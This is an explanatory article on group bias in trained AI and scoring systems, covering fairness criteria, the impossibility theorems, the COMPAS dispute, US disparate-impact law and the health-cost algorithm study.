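# Group bias in trained AI systems: how it arises, how it is measured and what research has found

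## What does it mean for a trained system to be biased against a group?

An AI system shows group bias when its errors, decisions, answers or descriptions differ systematically depending on the group a person belongs to. A group is any set of people who share an attribute such as sex, race, age, religion, disability, caste or accent. Researchers have looked for such differences in software that scores loan and job applicants, in face and speech recognition, and in chatbots. The word "bias" has different meanings in statistics, law and moral philosophy, so two people can agree on every measurement of a system and still disagree about whether it is biased.

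### How a system learns from examples

A lender might want software to screen loan applications. An engineer collects records of past loans rather than writing rules for who gets one. Each record contains what the lender knew about the applicant (income, debts, years in the current job, postcode) and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". A training program starts with arbitrary numerical weights on these pieces of information, predicts the label of every record, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the result is a model, a formula that estimates the chance of repayment for a new application. The lender approves everyone whose estimated chance is above a cut-off.

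Training looks for the function f that minimises the average of J(f(x), y) over the records, where x is the application, y is the label and J is a penalty for a wrong prediction. The formula does not mention groups, but their sizes affect the result. Suppose group A supplies 95 percent of the records and group B 5 percent. The average error is then 0.95 × (error on A) + 0.05 × (error on B), so a change that improves predictions for A by one percentage point lowers the average even if it worsens predictions for B by 18 points. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that even with a perfectly representative sample, a model will probably be less robust for a group that makes up 5 percent of the population.

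Collecting more data helps only in some cases. Suresh and Guttag tell a story of two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she adds pictures of women. Her colleague trains a model on job candidates and the ratings people gave them. His model rarely recommends women, and adding many more records of women changes nothing because the problem is in the labels. He wanted to predict how qualified candidates were but had only people's opinions of that, and more opinions from the same source have the same bias.

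A model trained on plentiful, accurately labelled data can still give different results for different groups. If members of one group repay loans less often because they are poorer, and they are poorer because earlier employers and lenders shut them out, a model that predicts repayment well will learn to predict lower repayment for that group. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, describe some of the useful regularities that data mining finds as "really just preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality".

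Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by the same repeated adjustment, but from text. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text. That text is full of remarks about men, women, nations and faiths, so to predict it well, the model needs information about which words people tend to use about whom. In post-training, developers train the model further, for instance on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and behaves as they intend. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and researchers can compare them to find out when a behaviour appeared. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. They differ from one input to the next, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training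 ends. Researchers study activations to learn how a model arrived at a particular answer.

### Four findings that share a name

Suppose the lender's model now screens 2,000 people, 1,000 from each group, and someone knows which of them would repay, though no real lender could know this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay: approved | 720 | 450 |
| Would repay: refused | 80 | 150 |
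| Would default: approved | 30 | 50 |
| Would default: refused | 170 | 350 |
| Approved in all | 750 | 500 |

Suppose a lender's model approves 75 percent of applicants from group A and 50 percent from group B. The lender can calculate this difference in outcomes from its own records.

A difference in error rates is a separate kind of disparity. Of the people who would repay, the model refuses 80 out of 800 in group A, or 10 percent, and 150 out of 600 in group B, or 25 percent. A creditworthy member of group B is two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in group A. Outside an invented example, this difference is much harder to establish because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

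Either gap can exist without the other. The base rate, meaning the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, is 80 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve 800 people in group A and 600 in group B, making no errors but still producing a 20-percentage-point gap in outcomes. If it approved exactly 600 people from each group, it would have to refuse 200 in group A who would have repaid. Statisticians have turned such comparisons into formal fairness criteria, several of which conflict when base rates differ.

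Suppose that applicants also write a short letter, and that a language model reads the letter and the name and contributes to the score. An auditor submits each of 500 applications twice, changing only the first name, so that one copy has a name common in group A and the other a name common in group B. The system approves 300 of the A copies and 270 of the B copies. Income, debts and letters are identical within each pair, so the 30 extra approvals are a response to the name and can't be explained by differences in base rates between the applicants. Researchers call this design a correspondence experiment. A system that never reads names would show no effect of names in such an experiment, even if its approvals were as unequal as those in the table above.

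Finally, the auditor asks the language model to complete 100 sentences about an unnamed borrower who stopped paying. In 70 of them, the model supplies a name common in group B, which is a stereotyped association. The test involves no decision, and the auditor cannot tell from the result alone whether the association affects the model's scores.

Researchers have used the phrase "racial bias" for quite different behaviours. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) lists three that had each been presented as clear cases of it. A system's numerical representations of words placed names associated with African Americans nearer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones. Software that rates the emotion in a sentence gave different scores depending on whether the names in it were associated with African Americans or European Americans. Software that detects abusive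 language rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than tweets without them. These behaviours also affect different people. The abuse detector disadvantages people because of how they write, while the other two behaviours concern people mentioned in a text.

### Proxies and intersectional groups

Deleting every record of group membership, as a lender worried by these results might do, seldom removes the information. Suppose 80 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A live in the northern postcodes, and 70 percent of group B and 30 percent of group A keep their savings at a credit union. If the groups are equally large and the two facts are independent within each group, a northern applicant with a credit-union account belongs to group B with probability (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 90 percent. The two facts together nearly replace the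 deleted record. Even if the model never infers anyone's group, a negative weight on northern postcodes will mostly affect group B.

A postcode used in this way is a proxy, which *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines as a feature that correlates with a protected class and whose use in a decision can result in indirect discrimination. (Statisticians also use "proxy" for a measurable stand-in for something nobody can observe, as when arrests stand in for crimes. The human ratings in the hiring story were a proxy in that sense.)

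Deleting the proxies as well is a problem because many of them are useful. Income, for example, correlates with group membership in most countries, but no lender can sensibly ignore it. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls this problem "redundant encodings" and finds no obvious way to determine how strong a correlation must be before it is worrying, or how relevant a factor must be to justify using it despite the correlation.

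Whether a system appears biased also depends on which groups are compared. Suppose a second version of the system reviews 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of group and sex. It approves 60 men and 80 women from group A, and 80 men and 60 women from group B. Each group gets 140 approvals out of 200, and so does each sex. An auditor who checks one attribute at a time therefore finds equal approval rates, even though the rate for women in group B is 20 percentage points lower than for women in group A. Groups defined by two or more attributes, such as Black women, are called intersectional groups, an idea that goes back to work the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw published in 1989.

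To isolate any effect of the combination of race and sex, an auditor needs separate results for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, cites an estimate that Black women are 256 percent more likely than white men to receive subprime loans, which lenders sell at higher cost to riskier borrowers. The two groups differ in both race and sex, so the figure does not separate the effects of race, sex and their combination. Small samples also make such audits harder. If 5 percent of a sample of 1,000 people belong to a minority and half of those are women, the auditor has data on only 25 minority women, and an error rate measured at 20 percent has a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way.

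### Statistical, moral and legal standards

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, treat bias as deviation from a standard and conclude that a system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Statistical bias is the narrowest sense of the term. If the lender's model gives members of group B an average repayment chance of 52 percent, and 60 percent of them repay, its estimates are statistically biased. Correcting the average to 60 percent removes that bias. A critic may still object on moral grounds that it is wrong to refuse people credit because of disadvantages that earlier discrimination created. A court would apply a legal standard, which may match neither the statistical standard nor the moral one.

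In Danks and London's examples, women made up 7.8 percent of US aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists, so both professions deviated statistically from the population. They add that the two numbers may not be equally informative, because the history of workplace discrimination against women makes a shortage of women more likely to reflect discrimination than a shortage of men, although unfair obstacles to men are also possible. Deciding whether either gap is unfair takes a moral standard and further facts about how the gap arose.

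Meeting one standard can require deliberately departing from another. Danks and London imagine developers of a system for allocating healthcare who train it on data adjusted to show the distribution they think is right, because accurate data would perpetuate an unjust one. The developers make the system statistically biased to avoid moral bias. A lender that leaves out a predictive variable because the law forbids its use similarly departs from a statistical standard to meet a legal one.

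*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) argues that merely statistical biases can produce bias that matters morally. It is answering a claim sometimes made in defence of algorithms, that data can be biased but the algorithm itself cannot. In the 95-to-5 example above, the instruction to minimise average error is neutral on its face, but it produces a system that is less accurate for the smaller group.

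### Allocative and representational harm

Researchers commonly sort the harms into two kinds. Allocative harm comes from giving or withholding something of value, such as a job or a loan. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, and Blodgett and colleagues count demeaning a group or failing to recognise that it exists as harms of this kind. Early examples of this came from search engines. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites findings that searches for "doctor" returned more images of men than of women, and that searches for "Black girls" brought up pornographic sites while searches for "white girls" did not.

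The same event can cause both allocative and representational harm. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a search engine that shows ads about criminal records more often when someone searches for an African American name. If a loan officer sees the ads and turns down an applicant because of them, the harm is allocative. The ads also cause representational harm by perpetuating a stereotype, even if nobody acts on them.

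A speech recogniser that mishears one accent more than another doesn't fit neatly under either allocational or representational harm, since it doesn't distribute resources or portray anyone. Blodgett and colleagues classify such differences in performance as representational harm, whereas *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) puts them in a separate category, "capability fairness", which a system satisfies when it performs equally well across groups or when the differences are justified.

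### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law draws a different distinction, between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a rule that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks a legitimate justification. The leading case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which an employer required a high-school diploma. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* recounts that the diploma had little to do with competence in the jobs concerned and that the requirement discriminated against Black employees. The Supreme Court has since accepted disparate-impact claims under the statutes on housing and on age discrimination in employment.

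In the lender's case, the experiment with swapped names is the obvious evidence of disparate treatment, though a lawyer could argue over whether a learned weight counts as a reason in the legal sense. A claim of disparate impact would start from the gap between 75 and 50 percent. The lender would reply that its score predicts repayment. The claimant could then point to the error rates, because a score that leads the lender to refuse a quarter of group B's good borrowers predicts their behaviour rather poorly.

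Whether that claimant could sue at all is now in dispute. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, issued a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on July 21. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency had not taken this position in the law's nearly 50 years. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the rule mainly on the wording of the statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and, in the agency's reading, does not mention effects. The agency also worries that liability for unequal results would lead lenders to consider race or sex when designing their policies, which the statute exists to prevent. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed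 the change. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report that names *Griggs* as a guide to applying the act, and many argued that a test of effects matters more as lenders adopt complex AI systems. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, as Rouzer reports.

The dispute reflects a real conflict between two legal aims. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes a paradox in which a designer must ignore the protected attribute to avoid disparate treatment but must consider it to avoid disparate impact, because proxies will otherwise bring it into the model unnoticed. He proposes altering the training data before the model learns from it. The Mortgage Bankers Association raises the same conflict in its challenge to a disparate-impact rule that New Jersey adopted, arguing that the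 rule forces lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Employment law may also change. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to rescinding decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination in hiring. The Supreme Court has also agreed to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reported that the case could affect how the doctrine works in employment.

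## Which statistical criteria compare groups, and why can they not all be met?

A group fairness criterion requires some statistic, such as an approval rate or an error rate, to be equal across groups. The usual criteria need at most four facts about each person: the group G; the outcome Y, which is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it does not; the decision D, which is 1 if the system makes a positive decision; and the score S, the system's estimate of the probability that Y is 1. For the lender, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay and D = 1 that the lender approves the loan. P(D = 1 ∣ G) is the probability of approval within a group. The lender's 2,000 applicants give these figures for four of the criteria:

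| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(D = 1 ∣ G), the selection rate | 75% | 50% |
| Equal opportunity | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G), the true positive rate | 90% | 75% |
| Equalized odds | the true positive rate, and also P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G), the false positive rate | 90% and 15% | 75% and 12.5% |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G), the positive predictive value | 96% | 90% |

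Demographic parity does not depend on whether applicants repay. Auditors often express a violation as an impact ratio, the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most-favoured group. Here the ratio is 50/75, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission developed for employment discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the ratio as a convention now general in fairness research. The ratio can mislead when selection rates are very high or very low. Rates of 4 and 3 percent differ by only one percentage point but fail the rule, with a ratio of 0.75. A lender that approves 90 percent of one group and 75 percent of another passes, with a ratio of 0.83, even though it refuses the second group two and a half times as often.

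Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving good borrowers in one group and an equal share of unqualified people in the other. This can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on the second group. Second, demographic parity rules out perfect prediction when base rates differ. They propose equalized odds instead, which requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that covers only people with the favourable outcome, here those who would repay. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria.

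Predictive parity compares people who received the same decision and requires the decision to be right equally often across groups. Calibration within groups extends this idea to scores. It requires P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G) = s for every score s, so that in each group, 70 percent of the applicants who score 0.7 repay. Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity, because the approved applicants in one group may have higher scores than those in another. Suppose a lender uses calibrated scores and approves everyone who scores above 0.5, and all of those people score either 0.9 or 0.6. In group A, 300 people score 0.9 and 100 score 0.6, so 330 of the 400 repay, or 82.5 percent. In group B, 100 score 0.9 and 300 score 0.6, so 270 of the 400 repay, or 67.5 percent.

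Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they use only the joint statistics of group, outcome and prediction. They show that systems with different causal structures can produce identical statistics, so no such criterion can establish why a gap exists. A correspondence experiment is better suited to finding the cause.

### Why the criteria conflict

Consider a system that flags people as likely to have some outcome. In a group of N people with base rate p, Np people have the outcome, and the system correctly flags Np × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the N(1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

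FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

This identity is the core of Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If PPV and TPR are the same in two groups and p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have base rates of 50 and 20 percent, and PPV and TPR are 0.8 in both:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
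| Correct flags (80% of these) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags (one for every four correct ones) | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A designer who wants equal false positive rates must let either TPR or PPV differ between the groups. Lowering the false positive rate in group 1 to 5 percent while keeping PPV at 0.8 would reduce TPR to 0.2, and the system would miss 400 of the 500 people it should find. Raising the rate in group 2 to 20 percent while keeping TPR at 0.8 would produce 160 wrong flags and 160 correct ones, so only half the flags in that group would be right. The designer can avoid this choice only if the system never flags anyone wrongly or finds none of the people it should.

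Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the base rate. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the selection rates differ by (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR). They are therefore equal only when the base rates are equal or when the system flags people with and without the outcome equally often. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a corresponding result for scores. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can have at most one of three properties: the same distribution in both groups, the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, or the same meaning in both groups. They note that researchers on educational and employment tests encountered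 such conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved the best-known theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It concerns scores with no cut-off applied. The three conditions are calibration within groups; balance for the positive class, which means that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups; and balance for the negative class, which means the same for people without the outcome. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

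A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let u be the average score of people with the outcome and v the average score of people without it. The two balance conditions require u and v to be the same in both groups. Each group must then satisfy pu + (1 − p)v = p. If the groups have different base rates, both can satisfy this equation only if u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument applies whether the scores come from software or human judges. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

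When groups have equal base rates, a system can meet all three conditions without being useful or fair. For example, a system that gives everyone the same score, equal to the common base rate, meets all three but provides no information about how individuals differ. The base rates must also be equal among the people the system will score, and adjusting the data set does not make them equal. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a hiring case in which Sariola and colleagues (2026) resampled the data to equalise base rates. Traditional measures then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 percent.

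Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated how large the violations have to be. If a score is calibrated for the population as a whole, a weighted sum of its miscalibration by group and its two imbalances equals its mean squared error multiplied by P(G = 1 ∣ Y = 1) − P(G = 1 ∣ Y = 0). This multiplier is the difference in group 1's share between people with and without the outcome. In the example above, group 1 supplies 500 of the 700 people with the outcome and 500 of the 1,300 without it, so the multiplier is about 0.33. A designer cannot change the multiplier but can make the score more accurate, and cutting the squared error by a third cuts the sum by a third. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only exchanges one violation for another. Violations in opposite directions cancel in the sum, so individual violations can be large even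 when the sum is small. Elzayn and Goldin also cite experiments by Bell and colleagues (2023), who found that tolerating small violations can let a system approximately meet several criteria at once.

### The COMPAS dispute

Much of this theory is a response to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe's software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' records over the following two years. The journalists treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest as reoffending.

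| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested: low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested: higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested: low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested: higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a higher-risk score, and white reoffenders were much more likely than black reoffenders to have a low score. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label was about equally accurate for both races. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, found that the scores were calibrated by race.

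Both calculations were correct, but they divide the same wrong labels by different totals. COMPAS wrongly labelled 805 black defendants higher risk, which is 45 percent of the 1,795 who were not rearrested but 37 percent of the 2,174 who were given that label. For white defendants, the 349 wrong labels are 23 percent of those not rearrested and 41 percent of those labelled higher risk. Different base rates account for most of the gap in false positive rates. If the positive predictive value and true positive rate had both been 60 percent for each race, the false positive rates would still have been about 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants, according to Chouldechova's identity.

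Some critics objected that a cut-off of 5 was too low, but Chouldechova also found a substantial imbalance at a higher cut-off. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how ProPublica built the two-year data set, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake affects the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates.

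Both sides face a more serious problem, because arrests are an imperfect record of offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some people counted as false positives may have reoffended without being arrested. If police catch offenders of one race more often than those of another, ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's predictive values could both be misleading.

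### Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that a gap in false positive rates is not in itself unfair. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course by the same standard. In both sections, one in five of the papers given a B deserved an A. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and the teacher gives 10 Bs, 2 of them wrongly. In section 2, 10 papers deserve an A and 20 deserve a B, and the teacher gives 20 Bs, 4 of them wrongly. The false positive rate, here the share of papers deserving an A that get a B, is therefore 10 percent (2 of 20) in section 1 and 40 percent (4 of 10) in section 2.

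A student in section 2 who wrongly received a B can complain about the mistake. But Long argues that he has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way, and so has no complaint that the procedure treated his section unfairly. Long also considers a case in which the authorities use COMPAS scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would then require a higher cut-off for black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants at equal risk were paid.

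This argument depends on what counts as a person's risk of error. Long measures it from what the decision-maker knows. If 80 percent of the defendants with some score are rearrested, each of them runs a 20 percent risk of needless detention, whatever their race. A defendant who will not reoffend might reply that they should be compared with other people who will not reoffend, among whom the risk does differ by race. Long answers that equal chances would be fair in a lottery among people whom the judge knew to be harmless. A judge who cannot identify them can equalise their chances only by detaining some white defendants and releasing black defendants with the same estimated risk. Long accepts different cut-offs where detention does more harm to one group, but justifies them by that harm rather than by the base rate.

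Chouldechova argues that the gap in false positive rates matters because it can lead to unequal penalties. If a high-risk label increases the penalty from t_min to t_max, the average penalty for people who do not reoffend differs between black and white defendants by (t_max − t_min) × (FPR_b − FPR_w), where FPR_b and FPR_w are the two groups' false positive rates. With ProPublica's error rates and a label that adds 12 months, black defendants who do not reoffend would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who do not reoffend. Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

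Long's argument is a good reason not to treat unequal false positive rates as proof of an unfair procedure. The extra months of detention remain, however, and Long grants that needless detention can do compounding damage to a community where it is common. Which error matters most also depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a further check, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician compares with a single cut-off.

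### Inframarginality

Error rates also depend on how risk is distributed within each group, including among people far from the cut-off. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) gives an example in which officers search every driver with at least a 10 percent chance of carrying contraband. Above that threshold, every white driver has a 75 percent chance and every black driver a 50 percent chance. Searches of white drivers therefore succeed more often, which suggests that officers search black drivers on weaker grounds, even though they apply the same standard to everyone. Economists call this inframarginality, because the success rate averages over everyone above the threshold, while discrimination concerns the standard applied at the threshold, or margin. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) credits Ayres (2002) with the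 first detailed discussion. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains that comparing repayment rates among approved borrowers can likewise suggest discrimination where none exists. One remedy, the threshold test, uses a statistical model to estimate the standard that officers applied to each group.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) applies the idea to Broward County. Police rearrested 21 percent of black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offences, so any single cut-off gives different false positive rates. If society is willing to detain anyone with at least a 25 percent risk, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to detain white defendants from a risk of 17 percent and black defendants from 31 percent. (One sentence of the 2018 version swaps these figures, which contradicts its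 conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a rule.) This would detain some low-risk white defendants and release some high-risk black defendants. If violence mostly harms people in the offender's own community, black residents would suffer much of the harm from those releases.

Hardt and colleagues had hoped that requiring equal error rates would push decision-makers to collect better data on the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that the requirement can instead reward less accurate predictions for that group. Their model ranked black defendants by risk slightly better than white defendants, but produced more false positives among them. When they deliberately made the scores of black defendants less accurate, the false positive rate for that group fell, but it matched the white rate only once the scores were barely better than random.

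Corbett-Davies and Goel do not regard calibration as sufficient either. Suppose black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, but black applicants tend to live in neighbourhoods where defaults are common. A bank that scores people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history, produces calibrated scores and can use them to refuse nearly every black applicant, including many with excellent finances. They prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everybody. That policy requires sound outcome data, which arrest records may not provide. They acknowledge that it is also harder to defend when an error harms members of one group more than members of another.

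### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

The impossibility theorems apply when a single output must meet all the conditions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) applies calibration to the scores and equal error rates to the decisions based on them. Approvals based on calibrated scores can have different predictive values across groups, as with the applicants who scored 0.9 or 0.6, which makes it possible to equalise the error rates.

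Their method takes the decision-maker's cut-off as given. It first looks for a pair of error rates that both groups can reach. In each group, people above the cut-off must still have the outcome often enough, and people below it rarely enough, to justify the decisions. The method then reassigns some people's scores, partly at random, to produce those error rates while keeping every score calibrated. It is sometimes impossible to achieve both equal error rates and calibration, but more informative data makes it more likely that both can be achieved. With COMPAS scores and a cut-off of 0.54, the method removed the racial gap in error rates and preserved calibration.

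Reich and Vijaykumar also simulated a lender, using survey data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. The most accurate model approved 79.5 percent of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1 percent of those with less. Their method approved 72.7 percent of creditworthy applicants in both groups and raised the lender's loss, on the scale they used, from 0.517 to 0.532. A model without the sensitive information approved fewer in both groups, 60.3 and 51.8 percent, and had a higher loss of 0.591.

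The method still leaves predictive values unequal, and two people with the same estimated risk can receive different decisions because the method changed one of their scores. The bank in Corbett-Davies and Goel's example also discriminates by blurring calibrated scores. Whether blurring is acceptable here depends on whether equal error rates are worth having, which is Long's question.

### Small, overlapping and unrecorded groups

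Calibration is especially hard to measure because it requires enough people at each level of the score. If 100 members of a minority are spread evenly over ten score levels, there are ten people at each, and an observed rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) sorts the predictions of several reoffending models into ten such levels and tests whether chance could explain the differences between black and white defendants. Only one model, a gradient boosting model, passed. Such a test does not measure how much a difference matters, because even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant with enough data, while a large one does not if there is too little.

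Every person belongs to many groups at once. COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men with the same score. An auditor who defines groups by one or more of ten yes-or-no attributes can form 59,048 different groups.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a long list, including overlapping groups. A typical algorithm finds a group and a range of scores where the average prediction differs from the average outcome, corrects those predictions, and repeats until no large discrepancy remains. The designer has to draw up the list in advance. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that such methods typically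 need tens or hundreds of thousands of samples for their statistical guarantees. The impossibility theorems still apply to multicalibrated scores, because the scores are calibrated within groups whose base rates may differ. No list covers every possible grouping, either. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that, unless predictions are perfect, each person belongs to some groupings where the scores are calibrated and others where they are not.

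Adding more criteria has a similar limit. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups differ at all in their data, a system can meet any finite set of criteria and still violate another, even when base rates are equal. Their definition of a criterion is broad enough to include differences in features that nobody would consider morally important. The theorem is therefore a better argument against certifying a system as fair once and for all than for concluding that every system is unfair in a way that matters.

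Auditors often do not know who belongs to which group, so they infer it. US law restricts when lenders may ask about race, and many employers and software companies hold no records of it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a person's race from the racial make-up of people with the same surname and of the neighbourhood where the person lives.

Errors in these guesses can hide a gap or exaggerate it. Suppose two groups are equally large, the lender approves 75 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, and the auditor mistakenly assigns a random 20 percent of each group to the other. The auditor will observe approval rates of 70 and 55 percent. The measured gap shrinks from 25 points to 15, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79, just short of the 0.8 needed to pass the four-fifths rule.

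Now suppose the auditor guesses group from postcode, assigning northerners to group B and southerners to group A. In fact, 80 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A live in the north, and the lender approves 50 percent of northerners and 75 percent of southerners regardless of group. The true approval rates are 70 percent for group A and 55 percent for group B, but the auditor observes 75 and 50. As in the first case, the guesses are wrong for 20 percent of people, but here the errors are related to the lender's decisions and inflate the gap from 15 points to 25.

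## Why do systems that score, see or hear people work worse for some groups?

Comparing error rates can show that a system works worse for one group, but not why. The cause matters because a fix for one may do nothing about another. Developers may have trained the model to predict the wrong outcome. The model may have learned from too few examples of a group, or from poor recordings or images of its members. It may also have learned to use signs of a person's group as a shortcut to the answer.

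### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who will need the most care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Outside researchers can rarely study such software closely, but this team had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records.

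The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Each year the software gave every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3 percent more active chronic conditions than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had more signs of uncontrolled illness than white patients with the same score.

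The software did not use race. Its task was to predict how much a patient would cost, and it did this well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, because they had less access to care. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 percent more active chronic conditions than white patients but cost only 12 percent more. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. A model trained to predict spending from such records will give a patient whose illness has gone untreated a lower score than an equally sick patient who received care.

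The scores were therefore roughly calibrated by race for predicting cost but badly miscalibrated for predicting illness. An auditor who tested the software only against cost, the outcome its developers had chosen, would have found little wrong.

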